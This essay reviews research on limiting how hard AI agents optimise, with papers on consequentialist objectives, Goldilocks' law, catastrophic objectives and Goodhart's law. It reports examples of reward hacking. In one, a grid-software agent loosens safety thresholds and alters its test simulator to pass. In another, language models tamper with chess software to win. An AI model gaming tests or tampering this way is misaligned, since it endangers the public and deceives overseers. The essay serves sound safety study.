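Marklund and colleagues examine what happens without a limit on how hard the agent searches. They consider a "consequentialist" objective, which scores only outcomes and not how the agent reaches them. The designers fix this objective before the agent learns about its surroundings.

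In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would probably do no great harm, because it would struggle to get any code accepted. The designers could forbid each trick once they knew about it, but they couldn't list every trick beforehand.

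The paper compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. An agent that knows the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary objective may rearrange everything and destroy nearly all the value in the world. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between the values of these two outcomes and call any result below it a catastrophe.

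They prove that to stay above the threshold, a perfectly capable agent needs an objective containing at least this much information about the true one:

bits required ≥ (1/a) × KL(t, v)

Here t is the safety threshold, and v is the average value from pursuing the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. KL(t, v) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and v. For each outcome, a capable agent has some chance of bringing it about on purpose, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in. Attainability, a, is the highest of these averages.

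We can think of the objective as a list of safe outcomes for the agent to aim at. Most will be impossible in the actual world, so the list needs about 1/a entries to include one the agent can reach. The KL term grows with the number of bits needed to identify each safe outcome.

Suppose t is 0.5, v is 0.001 and a is one in a million. The KL term is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Designers could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues are considering far larger objectives. In their coding example, an outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

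The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The true values of different outcomes must be independent, so an agent that learns that a pink car in the garage is good learns nothing about the value of the same car a metre to the left. Whether an outcome is good must also be independent of whether it is attainable. The paper claims that its results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods, but real preferences are far less independent than the theorem requires.

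Marklund and colleagues partly address the problem by sorting outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the groups' values are independent. The difficulty then depends on how easily the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this may still be very hard, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for nearly identical outcomes, but much less so for a broad group such as "the car is pink and nobody is hurt". If the agent could reach the easiest group half the time, the requirement in the example above would fall from 4 million bits to 8.

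So the theorem shows one way a highly competent agent could turn a slightly wrong objective into a disaster, but it doesn't establish that today's objectives contain too little information. It also doesn't apply if people keep correcting the objective as the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues suggest this, with the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

### Some limit beats the starting point

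The same paper has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. Their limited agent maximises

λ × mean proxy score − KL

where KL measures its distance from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies. This is the KL-penalised agent from earlier, with λ equal to 1/β. They prove that however few bits the designers can supply, there is some objective within that allowance and some λ above zero with which the agent does better on average than its starting point. The only condition is that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

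The proof uses a very faint copy of the true objective, made by multiplying every true value by a small number η and adding random noise. At first, the noise is as likely to push the agent towards a good policy as away from it, so on average it cancels out and leaves only the faint signal. The true value therefore starts to rise as λ increases from zero, at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies.

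For example, take two equally likely policies with true values of 0 and 1, which have a variance of 0.25. If η is 0.01 and λ is 0.1, the average true value rises from 0.5 to about 0.50025. This gain satisfies the theorem but is too small to justify building an agent.

The result doesn't give designers a value for λ, the size of the gain or a way to find either. It also doesn't apply to every objective. The proof assumes noise that is independent of the true values. A score that counts pink photographs as pink cars is wrong in a consistent direction, so even slight optimisation could make things worse. The baseline is also low, since an agent can do better than a robot lying on the floor and still be far from curing Alzheimer's. The theorem gives a reason to think some optimisation can be better than none, but it doesn't establish whether any safe amount is enough for the tasks in the first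 premise.

### Objectives that pass every test but one

Designers might hope to avoid the problem by testing the agent's objective thoroughly before deploying it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how strict the tests would have to be. They call an objective catastrophic if unlimited optimisation drives human value as low as it can go, wherever the agent starts and however it optimises.

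One of their examples is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the state where both trains go straight at 0.9, the two states where only one turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and the state where both turn and crash at 0. An agent might agree about the first three states but value the crash at 1. It would then pass any test that allows one disagreement in four. In general, if people consider no state perfect, only a test that allows no disagreement will exclude every catastrophic objective. With twenty switches, there are more than a million states to check.

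If the states are continuous, even a test that allows only tiny and rare disagreements with human values fails. An objective can always be constructed that matches those values almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst possible state. The probability of sampling the spike can be arbitrarily small, but a strong enough optimiser will still select that state.

An agent may choose a plan people dislike even if it values everything they value. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it puts more weight on the number of meals than the owners do, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely. This can happen whenever people dislike one of the efficient compromises, where improving one thing would make another worse.

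These theorems show only that catastrophic objectives exist. As Cross and colleagues say, the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one, and the spike is an unnatural construction. To estimate that likelihood, we would need to know which objectives training favours.

They also concern what happens as optimisation grows without limit, so they aren't evidence against an agent whose limit stays in place. Suppose experienced signallers let both trains go straight about a third of the time and cause a crash once in a million. A 0.1-quantiliser with the faulty objective, using these signallers as its reference, would crash the trains once in 100,000 times and otherwise send both straight. The average human value would be almost 0.9, compared with 0 for a maximiser. Cross and colleagues mention quantilisers as one possible way forward but don't analyse them.

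### A breaking point nobody can locate

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation because developers can't find out beforehand where optimisation becomes harmful. They say training falls short even with a perfect objective, because the model can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly, the data are finite, and the training process doesn't find the best model available. In practice the objective is also only a proxy. As an example of the consequences, they mention language models that were told to beat a strong chess program and often tampered with the game's software once they judged that they couldn't win fairly.

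Maier and colleagues then draw on mathematical work about the top-scoring fraction of a distribution, with results similar to those of Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed errors. If extreme errors in the score are more common than extreme true values, optimising further may stop helping or start to reduce the true value, in some cases without limit. Developers can't write down the true goal, so they can't measure how common extreme errors are. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default because a score can be wrong about complicated human preferences in so many ways.

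This is the weakest part of the argument. The mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, and having many ways to be wrong doesn't by itself make extreme errors more common than extreme successes. It's also unclear whether imperfect training makes matters worse, because a model that falls short of its objective may behave in unintended ways but also exploits the objective's flaws less.

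The limits that Maier and colleagues propose apply to training rather than to a planning agent's search. Developers would stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or use a model too small to optimise any further. But if nobody can locate the breaking point, developers can't tell whether their margin is wide enough or whether training has already passed that point. A quantiliser's designers have a similar difficulty in choosing q, but they know that halving q can at most double the expected hidden cost, whereas nobody has a comparable rule for the effect of another week of training.
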